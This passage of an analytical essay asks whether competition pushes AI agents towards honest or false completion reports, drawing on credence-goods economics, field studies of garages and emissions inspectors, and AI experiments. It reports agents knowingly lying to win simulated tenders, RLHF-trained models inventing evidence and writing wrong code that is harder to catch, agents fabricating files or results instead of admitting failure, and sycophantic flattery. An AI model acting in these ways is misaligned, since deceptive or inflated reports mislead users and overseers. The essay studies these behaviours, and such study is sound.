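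A sentence about fairness or joint earnings changed the sellers' behaviour far more than reputation or verifiability did. But honesty was unprofitable, as cooperative sellers without safeguards lost about 1 per round on average because they set their prices too low, while selfish sellers made 1.3 to 1.6. A real company could not sustain such losses without outside funding.

These markets cannot show whether AI buyers would leave a dishonest seller for an honest one, because all four sellers in a market had the same instructions. A buyer who left one selfish seller would find only other selfish sellers. Buyers had a real choice in Erlei's experiment with disclosed objectives, and they made use of it.

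### Training models to win customers

The sellers in these games could change their prices and tactics, but competition did not change the models themselves. Companies do change their models, and can win business by training them on what attracts customers. El and Zou (2025) studied this pressure in *Moloch's Bargain* by optimising language models to win over simulated audiences.

In the sales test, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14.0 percent increase in deceptive marketing. In a simulated election, models gained 4.9 percent in vote share and produced 22.3 percent more disinformation. On simulated social media, a 7.5 percent gain in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The models became more deceptive even when explicitly told to stay truthful.

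El and Zou rewarded models for winning, and deception increased as a side effect. In the credence-goods games, by contrast, the instruction to maximise earnings made cheating an obvious strategy for the selfish sellers. A company could therefore end up with a less truthful model unintentionally. However, the audiences were simulated, so customers who believed a false advertisement never had to use the product. Deception rose alongside sales, but this does not prove that it caused the increase in sales.

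Completion reports also differ from marketing in that they come after the work rather than before the purchase. The same pressure could affect these reports if companies train agents on user approval of the finished job, since a confident false report may win approval just as a false advertisement wins a sale.

### AI agents bidding for a contract

A Reuters article from September 2026, *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (Baptista and Chen, 2026), described agents that lied about their abilities in order to win a simulated business tender, and lied more after a chance to learn from earlier rounds. The experiment comes from *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), published in March, which tested three Chinese and three American models.

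The study had 50 scenarios, covering work from technology consulting to retail. In each, a client described what it needed, and two agents competed for the job. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the client and saw only what the agents told it. Another copy of GPT-4o compared the agents' statements with their private profiles and counted the false claims.

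The agents then reviewed a bidding session and rewrote their own instructions before trying again. The figures below are for agents that had no explicit permission to deceive.

| Model | Sessions with a false claim, before and after (%) | Turns with a false claim, before and after (%) | Bids won, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 88 → 94 | 52 → 68 | 8 → 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 84 → 92 | 40 → 60 | 4 → 20 |
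| Kimi-K2 | 88 → 92 | 44 → 56 | 2 → 32 |
| GPT-5 | 94 → 98 | 64 → 78 | 6 → 48 |
| Grok-4 | 86 → 90 | 36 → 48 | 10 → 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90 → 96 | 54 → 70 | 4 → 36 |

Baptista and Chen report that 84 to 88 percent of the Chinese models' sessions contained a false claim, and that deception then rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. That rise is in the share of deceptive turns (individual statements in the bidding). The share of sessions with a false claim rose by only 4 to 8 points, since it was already close to its maximum.

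Ying and colleagues conclude that competition pushes agents towards deception because deception wins bids. Their results support the claim that competition pushes agents towards deception better than the claim that deception wins bids. After learning, Qwen won more than five times as many bids as before, but its false claims per session rose only from 3.62 to 3.74. None of the six models increased its false claims by as much as 0.5 per session. Much of the improvement in winning bids may therefore have come from more persuasive presentation.

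Other results support this. Explicit permission to deceive made agents lie in more turns but barely changed how many bids they won before learning. In one pairing, Kimi against Qwen, the reported win rate was 80 percent without permission and 66 percent with it. Agents guided towards honest strategies also improved, and Gemini won every bid.

Those "honest" agents still made false claims, though. Gemini and Kimi did so in a smaller share of their turns, but their total number of false claims per session rose above five. The experiment therefore does not cleanly compare truthful bidders with lying ones. Deceptive strategies carried over better to new tenders. After practising them in one scenario, Qwen won all nine new scenarios, compared with 67 percent after guidance towards honesty.

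The agents generally knew they were deceiving. Without guidance towards honesty or deception, Gemini decided to deceive in 80 percent of turns and Qwen in 60 percent, according to their private reflections. When asked to assess their own statements, the agents identified every deception the auditor had found. After guidance towards deception, Gemini identified only 67 percent and Qwen 70 percent. A buyer might therefore learn something by asking an agent to check its own report, but perhaps least from the agents trained hardest to win.

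The client could not check bids and never saw any finished work, so the experiment tests competition where buyers are easiest to fool. A company that won a real contract by exaggerating would still have to deliver, and might lose the client afterwards. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may miss these long-term effects on reputation.

### What the games leave out

The experiments are better evidence about buyers than about the honesty of AI sellers. In Erlei's studies, roughly 1,500 people acted as buyers with some real money at stake, and their response to price and disclosure does not depend on why Claude cheated. The sellers' behaviour, however, depends heavily on their instructions. A model told that its only objective is to earn as much as possible in a game may cheat because it has understood the game, so its cheating is weak evidence of how often it would falsely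 report a finished task to a user.

Even the sellers with no stated objective had instructions to play a role and find a strategy. The two credence-goods studies with AI each tested one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-5.1, and both are now several versions old. Ying and colleagues tested six models but used a single model to judge every bid and count every lie. Newer models might cheat less, or they might be better at identifying when cheating is profitable.

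The games may also understate the effect of reputation. Players in the repeated markets knew that round 16 was the last, so sellers had no reason to protect their reputations in that round. Buyers who expect cheating in the last round have less reason to reward honesty in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Companies that sell AI agents do not know which task will be a customer's last, and they can lose far more than a student playing for a few euros.

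These sellers chose between a small and a large service, or described abilities listed in a profile, without doing any real work. An agent reviewing 80 files has to decide when to stop reading, keep track of what it has read, and describe the result. It can falsely report that it finished because it lost track, which cannot happen to a seller who picks one of two services.

Other tests do give agents real tasks, but the agents don't compete for customers. Baptista and Chen describe a study from December 2025 in which 11 agents ran into missing files, broken tools and other obstacles. Agents guessed at answers, substituted other sources, simulated results or fabricated files instead of admitting failure. To measure the effect of competition, an experiment would have to give tasks like these to rival agents and let buyers switch between them after reading their reports.

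## Field studies of whether competition reduces fraud by experts

In undercover tests, many dentists, mechanics and taxi drivers have cheated their customers. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review several such tests. In Switzerland, a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 (28 percent) recommended treatment. In a study of taxis in Athens, about 45 percent of drivers took at least a short detour, and 11 percent asked for more than the correct fare for the distance they drove. When the economist Henry Schneider took a car to garages undercover, more than half of the repairs were unnecessary.

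Charging for work that nobody did seems to be less common. *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015) notes that garages overcharged Schneider on only 3 of 51 visits, by an average of $32. This may be because customers can check a bill against the finished work more easily than they can judge whether they needed the work. Mechanics may also regard a false bill as worse than an unnecessary repair. The low rate is mildly encouraging, since a false completion report most resembles a false bill, but agent work is often harder to check than a repair.

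### Garages with more rivals nearby

Rasch and Waibel studied false bills at German garages, using tests by ADAC, the country's largest automobile club. In 2006 and from 2008 to 2010, the club took members' cars that were due for inspection and gave each one the same five faults: a dead number-plate lamp, low pressure in the spare wheel, a loose exhaust, low coolant and a misaligned headlight. All five appear on the manufacturers' inspection checklists. The club accepted whatever the garage recommended, then checked whether it had billed for more repairs than it had carried out, which counted as overcharging.

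Six of the 134 garages overcharged, and five of those six had fewer competitors within ten kilometres than the typical garage in the sample. Rasch and Waibel estimate that strong local competition lowers the probability of overcharging by 7.8 percentage points, after accounting for the garage's finances, competence and distance from a motorway. They drew the same conclusion in the published version of the study (Rasch and Waibel, 2018).

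With only six cases, at least five would fall in the less competitive half about 10 percent of the time even if competition made no difference. The 7.8-point estimate is statistically significant only when the other factors are included, although it held up under several statistical methods. The tests also can't distinguish a dishonest bill from a careless one. Garages that found fewer of the planted faults were more likely to overcharge, which could reflect either dishonesty or carelessness.

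Rasch and Waibel explain the result through second opinions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a garage earns 3 on an honest small job and 10 if it does the same job but sells it as a large one. Lying earns more on average if more than 30 percent of customers accept the inflated recommendation. When another garage is nearby, more customers get a second opinion, so fewer accept and lying earns less.

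Other experiments cast some doubt on this explanation. In a study of German computer repair shops (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2023, *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*), some customers mentioned that they had already been to another expert. The shops did not repair more of these customers' computers or charge them less. In the Swiss dental study, the patient sometimes told the dentist that he had put his X-ray on a website and was waiting for other dentists' opinions. Dentists then recommended unnecessary treatment only slightly less often, and the difference was not statistically significant. Kerschbamer and colleagues suggest that a shop may expect a customer on a second visit to accept almost anything, because a third visit takes time and will probably save little. Second opinions probably protect users of agents even less, since an agent often finishes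 the task before the user can consult another one.

### Regular customers and online ratings

Schneider also tested whether garages treat customers better when they expect them to return. He presented himself as a possible regular on some visits and as a one-time customer on others. If the threat of losing future business keeps sellers honest, the regular should have got better service. Schneider found little sign that the prospect of repeat business affected which repairs the garages did, though it did affect the diagnosis fee, which customers can easily compare. Garages were also more likely to recommend repairs when they had spare capacity, as Darby and Karni had predicted.

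The German tests suggest the opposite. Breakdown services tow cars from the motorway to the nearest garage, so garages close to a motorway probably serve more people who will never return. Rasch and Waibel estimate that garages within 1.5 kilometres of a motorway were 7.7 percentage points more likely to overcharge, though this result again depends on the same six garages. Schneider's result also concerns unnecessary and inadequate repairs, which even a regular customer would find hard to recognise, whereas the German result concerns bills for repairs that a customer could sometimes check by looking at the lamp.

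Ratings could give a seller a reason to treat every customer well, even those who won't come back. But reviewers of a credence good may not know whether the seller cheated them. Kerschbamer and colleagues tested whether ratings are still informative by taking laptops with a simple, known fault to computer repair shops in Germany. Shops with better ratings charged less for the same repair.

Reviewers wrote mostly about whether the staff were friendly and the repair worked, and less about price. So the shops that did well on things customers could see also tended to be more honest about things they couldn't see. But the experiment did not change any shop's rating, so it doesn't show that ratings made shops honest, and honest shops may simply be friendlier.

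Ratings were useful only if they were genuine. The review site Yelp separates the reviews it recommends from those it considers less reliable. Shops with more positive recommended reviews charged less, while shops with more positive non-recommended reviews charged more. A customer who treated all reviews equally could therefore have chosen a worse shop.

In the OverclaimBench results, the agents that finished more reviews were not more candid about the reviews they left unfinished. Buyers of AI agents therefore have little reason to expect the same connection, or to choose an agent that does well on tasks they can check in the belief that it will be honest on the rest.

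Kerschbamer and colleagues also tested whether customers can protect themselves by learning more about the problem. They loosened the memory modules in working laptops, which made the laptops beep and show a black screen. Websites that interpret the beeps suggest a problem with the memory or, less probably, the main board. Any repair shop that opened the case would see the loose modules and only have to push them back in.

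Some customers told the shop what they had found online. Those who correctly mentioned the memory paid about as much as customers who said nothing, but those who gave the wrong diagnosis paid substantially more. Since customers can't tell whether their own diagnosis is right, they do better on average to keep it to themselves. This fits Hyndman and Ozerturk's theory that customers with imprecise information can be easier to cheat. Naming a low price limit also saved little, and naming a high one more than doubled the average price, though that price stayed well below the limit.

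### Drivers who return to the garage that passed them

In all these repair studies, the customer loses when the seller cheats. Vehicle inspections differ because the driver wants the car to pass whether or not it meets the standard.

Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, studied emissions inspections in California, where most drivers had to get a certificate every two years from a private garage of their choice. The garages failed too few cars, even though they could earn money by repairing the ones they failed. Hubbard compared their results with roadside tests by state officials, which had no consequences for the driver, and found that garage inspectors cut the failure rate from about 40 percent to about 20 percent. They could do this by warming up the engine first or by being less strict about the condition of the parts.

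The exception was that new-car dealers were not lenient with recent models whose warranty covered emissions repairs. Drivers of these cars paid nothing for the repairs, so they had little reason to mind a failure.

Hubbard followed drivers from one inspection to the next to find out why garages were so lenient. The data covered 7,519 cars inspected in late 1992 at one of 29 garages in Fresno. The garages were close together, mostly along one busy road, so drivers could easily switch. Hubbard could match about a third of the cars to an inspection two years earlier. After adjusting for price, type of garage and other factors, Hubbard estimated that drivers had a 70 percent chance of returning to the same garage after a pass and a 54 percent chance after a failure. These figures apply only to drivers who used one of the 29 garages both times, so the true return rates were somewhat lower.

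Hubbard considered other reasons why drivers might leave a garage after a failure. Drivers who switched after failing chose much the same garages as drivers who switched after passing, which suggests they weren't looking for a garage better suited to a car in poor shape. Newcomers to Fresno failed no more often than established residents, which suggests that people who move around a lot don't own dirtier cars. The simplest explanation is that drivers took a failure as a sign that the garage was unhelpful.

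Drivers also seem to have heard which garages failed fewer cars, since they favoured those garages even though regulators had kept failure rates from being published. A failure rate ten percentage points higher reduced a garage's customers by about as much as a price increase of $4.67. Altogether, Hubbard estimates that failing one more car a month reduced a garage's inspection revenue by $97.69 a month on average in the long run. Profit fell by about $47, which Hubbard considers comparable to what a garage would earn from repairing one more car.

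In Hubbard's study, drivers in Fresno strongly influenced garages even though each behaved as if they had heard of only about two inspections at each garage. They believed that garages differed a lot, were suspicious even of the one they used, and could easily switch. Hubbard suggests that measures which lower switching costs or encourage scepticism could improve markets such as health care, where patients are more trusting and less mobile.

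This is good evidence that easy switching pushes sellers to do what customers want, but here the drivers wanted them to pass cars that should have failed.

### More rivals and more lenient tests in New York

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) compared places with more and less competition, which Hubbard did not do. It used about 28 million emissions tests from 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on price. Most also serviced and repaired cars, so a regular customer could be worth a lot. A 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, needed an estimated $2,200 of work a year. Failing a test made drivers 11 percent less likely to return the following year.

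For each additional station within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks), the share of cars that passed rose by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Overall, 93 percent of cars passed. If the other 7 percent are the cars that should fail, each additional rival led stations to pass roughly one in a hundred of them. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to the sixth. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 of the passes over the four years would have been failures if no station had had a rival that close.

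Busy areas might have higher pass rates for innocent reasons, such as newer cars. Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's age, make, model and mileage, and for the neighbourhood. They then looked at cases where competition should matter more or less:

| Tests | Change in pass rate for each extra rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 (easier to pass falsely) | +0.25 |
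| Cars from 2001 onwards (harder to pass falsely) | about 0 |
| Stations open for more than a year | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | about 0 |

In New York, competition raised the pass rate only for cars from 2000 or earlier, because the rules made fraud easier with those cars. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes, for instance by disconnecting the battery, but the computer's self-checks then show as incomplete until the car has been driven for a while. Inspectors could pass an older car with two incomplete checks, but a newer car with only one. In a laboratory study, half of the faulty cars could pass after a mechanic erased their codes if the rules allowed two incomplete checks. Allowing only one halved the opportunities for fraud.

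Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch stations when others were nearby, perhaps because their time was worth more to them. Competition made stations more lenient only towards the other customers, who were readier to leave. This is unusually direct evidence about the role of switching.

New stations badly needed customers, since 40 percent of them closed within a year. With each additional rival, their pass rate rose about four times as much as that of established stations. Bennett and colleagues conclude that entrants lead a "race to the bottom". But among stations without rivals, new ones were stricter, with a pass rate almost one percentage point lower. By these estimates, new stations were more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five rivals within 0.2 miles, and the average station had 1.6 such rivals.

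Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove competition caused the leniency. They compared ordinary stations with those that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's. The latter can't lose customers, so competition shouldn't raise their pass rate, and it didn't. Their pass rate fell when other stations were nearby, by much more than it rose at ordinary stations. Competition doesn't explain this fall, so areas with many stations may differ in ways that the controls missed. The results for older cars and luxury cars are harder to explain without competition.

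The effect of an extra rival is also small compared with total fraud. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that inspectors falsely pass 20 to 50 percent of cars that should fail. The effect may be small partly because a station without a neighbour on the next block still has rivals a short drive away.

Bennett and colleagues suggest that fixing prices can push stations into cheating, because it removes legitimate ways to compete. But the garages in Hubbard's study set their own prices, from about $20 to $65, and still passed about half of the cars that should have failed. AI companies also set their own prices, which might reduce cheating but may not prevent it.

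### A third credit rating agency

Credit rating agencies also sell verdicts about how likely a company is to repay its debts. The company pays for the rating and wants a high one so it can borrow more cheaply. Investors use the rating for free and lose money if it is too generous. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, and many policymakers thought more competition would improve it.

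In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested the effect of competition as a third rating agency, Fitch, grew into a serious rival to the two older ones. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could check whether the older agencies' ratings changed most where Fitch gained most.

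They found three changes, all for the worse:

- Ratings rose. A typical increase in Fitch's share went with a rating one step higher for about one company in five, for example A instead of A−. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time, it was about one in nine.
- Ratings explained less of the difference in the interest rates that investors demanded on bonds.
- Ratings became worse at predicting default. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies with low ("speculative") ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with high ("investment-grade") ones. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

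Companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others, which suggests that Fitch's growth was not concentrated where defaults were hard to predict. Companies that shopped around for a better rating could not get rid of a bad one by going to Fitch, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated practically every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the company paid.

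Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the most likely explanation, because a new rival reduces the profit an agency can expect from a reputation for accuracy. They present their results as support for Klein and Leffler's argument that sellers need a profit margin to stay honest.

In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) reexamined the effect of Fitch's market share and found no relation between it and the level of ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence that competition inflated corporate ratings is therefore weaker than the evidence on emissions tests, where Bennett and colleagues could compare different cars and customers in the same market.

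Even Becker and Milbourn cite evidence that competition doesn't always make verdicts worse. Hong and Kacperczyk found that it had positive effects on equity analysts, who advise investors on shares. Another study found that ratings of insurance companies improved when Standard & Poor's began to compete with A.M. Best, which had been the only agency rating them.

### Whether cheap checking explains the disagreement

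Rasch and Waibel found less fraud among garages that had more rivals, while Bennett and colleagues found more fraud among vehicle inspectors that had more rivals. Rasch and Waibel argue that the results differ because the effect of competition depends on whether the customer gains or loses from the fraud. A driver billed for an imaginary repair wants to avoid that garage, but a driver whose polluting car passes inspection wants to go back to the same inspector.

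| Market | Who loses from a false report | What happened with more competition or better reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Garages in Germany | The customer | Fewer false bills, but only six cases |
| Garages that Schneider visited | The customer | Little or no improvement for apparent regulars |
| Computer repairs in Germany | The customer | Better-rated shops charged less |
| Emissions tests in New York | The public | More false passes |
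| Corporate credit ratings | Investors, who don't pay for the rating | Higher and less accurate ratings, though this is disputed |
| Equity analysts | Investors, who pay indirectly for the advice | Positive effects |

Ease of checking can't explain the difference between garages and inspectors. A driver learns the result of an emissions test at once and may well know that the car is in bad shape. That isn't enough to keep inspectors honest, because drivers who notice a false pass don't mind it.

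How easily customers can check the work helps explain differences among markets where the customer bears the loss from fraud. The garages in Schneider's study did many unnecessary repairs, which even regular customers could not recognise, and the prospect of repeat business made little difference. False bills, which are easier to check, were rare in that study, and German garages issued them less often where they had more rivals. In the laboratory markets, competition also reduced fraud most when buyers noticed every bad purchase. But no field study has varied how easily customers could check while holding the rest of the market constant.

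Becker and Milbourn point out two differences between equity analysts and credit rating agencies. Analysts make short-term predictions that investors can soon check, whereas agencies often rate a bond ten or twenty years before the final repayment. Analysts also earn their money indirectly from the investors who use their advice, while agencies are paid by the companies they rate. Both differences should give analysts more reason to be accurate, so the comparison can't show which matters more.

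In New York, a false pass harms the public, and the state tries to check stations on the public's behalf. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, which together with customer complaints led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109. Stations still competed by being lenient. The stricter rule for newer cars apparently stopped them from competing by erasing codes, because it made a false pass harder to produce. Checking can therefore offset the pressure of competition, but it has to protect the people who are harmed, and customers may not want to help.

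Firms that face competition can suffer when their misconduct comes to light. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) summarises a study of corporate misconduct in general. Firms that had misbehaved later did worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only for firms under competitive pressure. Firms under competitive pressure also spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. The study concludes that competition is an effective deterrent. Its results don't contradict those from New York, because customers have no reason to punish a station for doing them a favour.

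### Agents whose users pass the work on

An agent that reports on its own work passes or fails it, as an inspector does. "All 80 files reviewed" is a pass, and "I read 11 and stopped" is a failure. But unlike the car owner, a person who asks for a review and also depends on it wants the report to be true. If a shop owner's agent falsely reports a security review as complete, she still has the security hole in her website. Her interest is much like that of the German garages' customers, who want an accurate bill.

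The inspection studies are still useful here, because they show how often customers leave a seller who gives them bad news. In the honesty condition described earlier, *a* is the share of buyers who leave after an honest report of failure. Hubbard's return rates of 70 and 54 percent mean that 23 percent of the drivers who would otherwise have returned left because of a failure. The figure from New York is 11 percent. Keeping the other invented numbers from the first example (*f*/*W* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.8), honesty pays for the seller if the detection probability is at least

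- (0.11 + 0.1)/0.8 ≈ 0.26 with the New York figure, and
- (0.23 + 0.1)/0.8 ≈ 0.41 with Hubbard's.

People who use agents may react differently from drivers. A driver can blame the car for a failed inspection, but when an agent reports failure, the failure is its own, so more users might leave. But drivers also have reason to suspect a garage that fails them, because it may profit from the repair. An agent has less to gain from reporting failure, so its users may find the report easier to believe.

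The parallel with inspectors is much closer when the user passes the agent's work to someone else. Suppose a contractor uses an agent to review a client's code and is paid when the client receives a report of a complete review. If the agent admits that it skipped most of the files, the contractor has to finish the job or explain the gap. If it falsely claims to have read everything, the contractor gets paid and the client is left with any flaws the review missed. An employee whose manager wants a finished analysis by Friday is in a similar position, as is a supplier who has to show a customer that it has checked its products.

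A contractor like this may prefer an agent that always reports success, even without wanting to deceive anyone. Bennett and colleagues note that customers can reward a firm for breaking the rules without knowing that it does so. Similarly, the contractor may notice only that one agent's reports cause trouble with clients and another's do not. In the honesty condition, *a* is then high and the detection probability is low, because the contractor usually discovers a false report only if the client does. If the contractor knows about the false reports and doesn't mind them, *b* is zero. No detection probability can then make honesty the better strategy for the agent, and easier switching between agents makes the problem worse.

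Contractors have more reason than car owners to want true reports, provided that their clients are likely to discover flaws while it still matters. A client who finds a flaw may blame the contractor, refuse to pay or hire someone else, whereas nobody holds a driver responsible two years later for a false pass.

Credit ratings resemble cases where one person chooses the AI agent and another relies on its reports. For example, an employee might choose the agent while a manager uses its reports to make decisions. Like an investor relying on a credit rating, the manager can't penalize the agent's maker by switching to another agent, unless the manager also decides which agent the company buys. Competition is more likely to reward honest reports when the same person chooses the agent and bears the loss, but only for failures that person can discover.

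## What people and graders reward when they judge AI work

People who want a true completion report can still reward a false one if they can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished. Buyers use these judgments to decide which agent to hire again, and AI companies use people's ratings and automated graders' scores to train the next model.

### How well people spot wrong answers

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train language models, people rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Training then adjusts the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affects people's ability to judge the answers.

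The researchers chose two tasks where they knew whether the model was right. In the first, the model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students with experience in the programming language Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could write their own tests and run the program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and they did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after its training.

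For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two sources of ratings. One was Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The other was a set of earlier human verdicts on arguments of the same kind.

| Task and source of ratings | Change in approval (points) | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after (%) | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
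| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Reading, earlier verdicts | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Training made people approve more answers but barely made the answers more accurate. In one version of the reading task, people ended up wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

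The last column gives a rough idea of the detection probability. The students caught about 70 percent of the wrong programs before training and 52 percent after it. In the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 53 to 30 percent with one source of ratings and from 59 to 35 percent with the other. In the first example of the honesty condition, honesty paid if the detection probability was at least 0.375. All three detection rates were above that level before training, but only the rate for programs was afterwards. Real buyers may catch fewer errors than these evaluators, who knew to look for them, or they may catch more, because a buyer can use a program for months.

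The trained model had learned to make its errors harder to see. In the reading task, it invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on tests, and wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests and the untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent, but the student's own tests exposed errors only in the untrained model's program.

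Nobody had told the model to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues had no large collection of human ratings for the programming task, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because students in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The students' verdicts correlated more strongly with this rule (0.59) than with whether the program worked (0.49). When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

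Both models were small and are now old (the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder), so the error rates are weak evidence about current agents. Current models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but that doesn't show whether people can spot the mistakes that remain. The evaluators also judged answers and programs, not reports about work. A false completion report could be even harder to catch, because the evidence against it may be in a log the reader never opens.

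### What developers believed about their own speed

Users can misjudge even how long their work takes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

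The developers expected AI to cut task time by 24 percent, but it increased task time by 19 percent. After the study, they still believed AI had cut it by 20 percent.

The slowdown finding is out of date because the developers used tools from early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February 2026, it estimated that AI cut task time by 18 percent for those ten and by 4 percent for the newcomers, though both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because some developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason.

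Whether developers still overrate the help they get from AI is less clear. In METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR had no measured times to check this against, but it gives reasons to doubt the figure. Its own staff, who knew about the gap in the first trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was able to examine published work by two of them, and is confident that both overstated the gain.

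These results don't show that developers accept unfinished work. In the first trial, another developer typically reviewed each change before it went into the project. But a buyer who overrates an agent's usefulness has less reason to leave after catching a false report. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found this sort of tolerance among people who felt that AI let them do more. Even consequential errors made no significant difference to how they used it. One of them, a lawyer in Germany, used chatbots for translation in her practice although she had noticed that they can present wrong results very believably. Such users keep *b* small in the honesty condition, where *b* is the share of buyers who leave after discovering a false report.

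Experience may still make users better at noticing failures. Mittal and colleagues surveyed experienced users, who thought the most serious failures were also the hardest to notice. But users who had encountered a particular failure thought it was easier to notice than users who had only imagined it did. People may learn what to look for, or some of those who only imagined the failure may have encountered it without noticing.

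### Flattering answers and honest refusals

A buyer who can tell an honest answer from a dishonest one may still prefer the more welcome answer. The best-known evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). *Sycophancy* means excessively agreeing with users or flattering them. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

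Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They said they were 13 percent more likely to use the sycophantic AI for similar questions, both in the live chat and in the imagined disputes where they were told the reply came from an AI. They also trusted it more, although it left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

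In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and another to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer approval to disapproval, but it did not test whether they prefer flattery to a balanced answer. Users may mind honesty less from an agent that reports stopping after 11 files, because it is not criticising them. Participants also could not find out later that the chatbot had been wrong about their quarrel, whereas a user can sometimes discover that an agent never opened a file.

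Users do object to flattery when it is obvious enough, and their complaints can make a company reverse a release. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, after a public backlash against its sycophancy. Users could see that problem by reading the answers, but a false claim to have read 80 files looks the same as a true one, so they have nothing to complain about until they check.

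The closest experiment to a choice between an honest and a dishonest completion report is about answering questions. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed 599 people a series of 18 exchanges with an AI, in which some answers were correct and some were hallucinations. For most groups, the AI also refused to answer some questions, either rarely or often, with or without giving a reason such as conflicting information.

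Participants were most satisfied with correct answers. They preferred hallucinations to refusals, even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers. Explaining a refusal made it more acceptable only when refusals were rare. Even when the AI rarely refused and explained why, average satisfaction was slightly lower than with an AI that never refused.

The refusals did not earn the AI any extra trust either. Participants did not rate its answers as more accurate than those of a system that never refused, though they might have reasoned that a system that sometimes declines to answer is more reliable when it does. In the models of reputation described earlier, a seller accepts a loss now because customers will think better of it later. If honest refusals do not improve customers' opinion, the seller gets nothing in return for that loss.

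If satisfaction predicts which buyers stay, this result suggests that *a*, the share who leave after an honest report of failure, could be as large as *b*. In that case, if the company also earns a fee for claiming success, honesty is not more profitable at any detection probability. But participants never learned for certain which answers were false and lost nothing by believing them, so the experiment may greatly understate how angry a deceived customer would be. A refusal also gives the user nothing, whereas an agent that admits to a partial review still delivers the part it completed.

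No experiment up to December 2026 seems to have tested which report users prefer when they see the same unfinished task with one report that admits the gap and another that claims success. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) includes a study of everyday work in which 198 people wrote emails and got feedback from assistants that varied in sycophancy, but the assistants judged the users' work, not their own. A direct test would need users who depend on the result. Researchers would ask them which agent they want for the next task, let some of them discover the false report, and then ask again. The first answers would show how much business an honest agent loses by admitting a failure, and the second how much a dishonest agent loses when customers find out.

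### How ratings become an agent's habits

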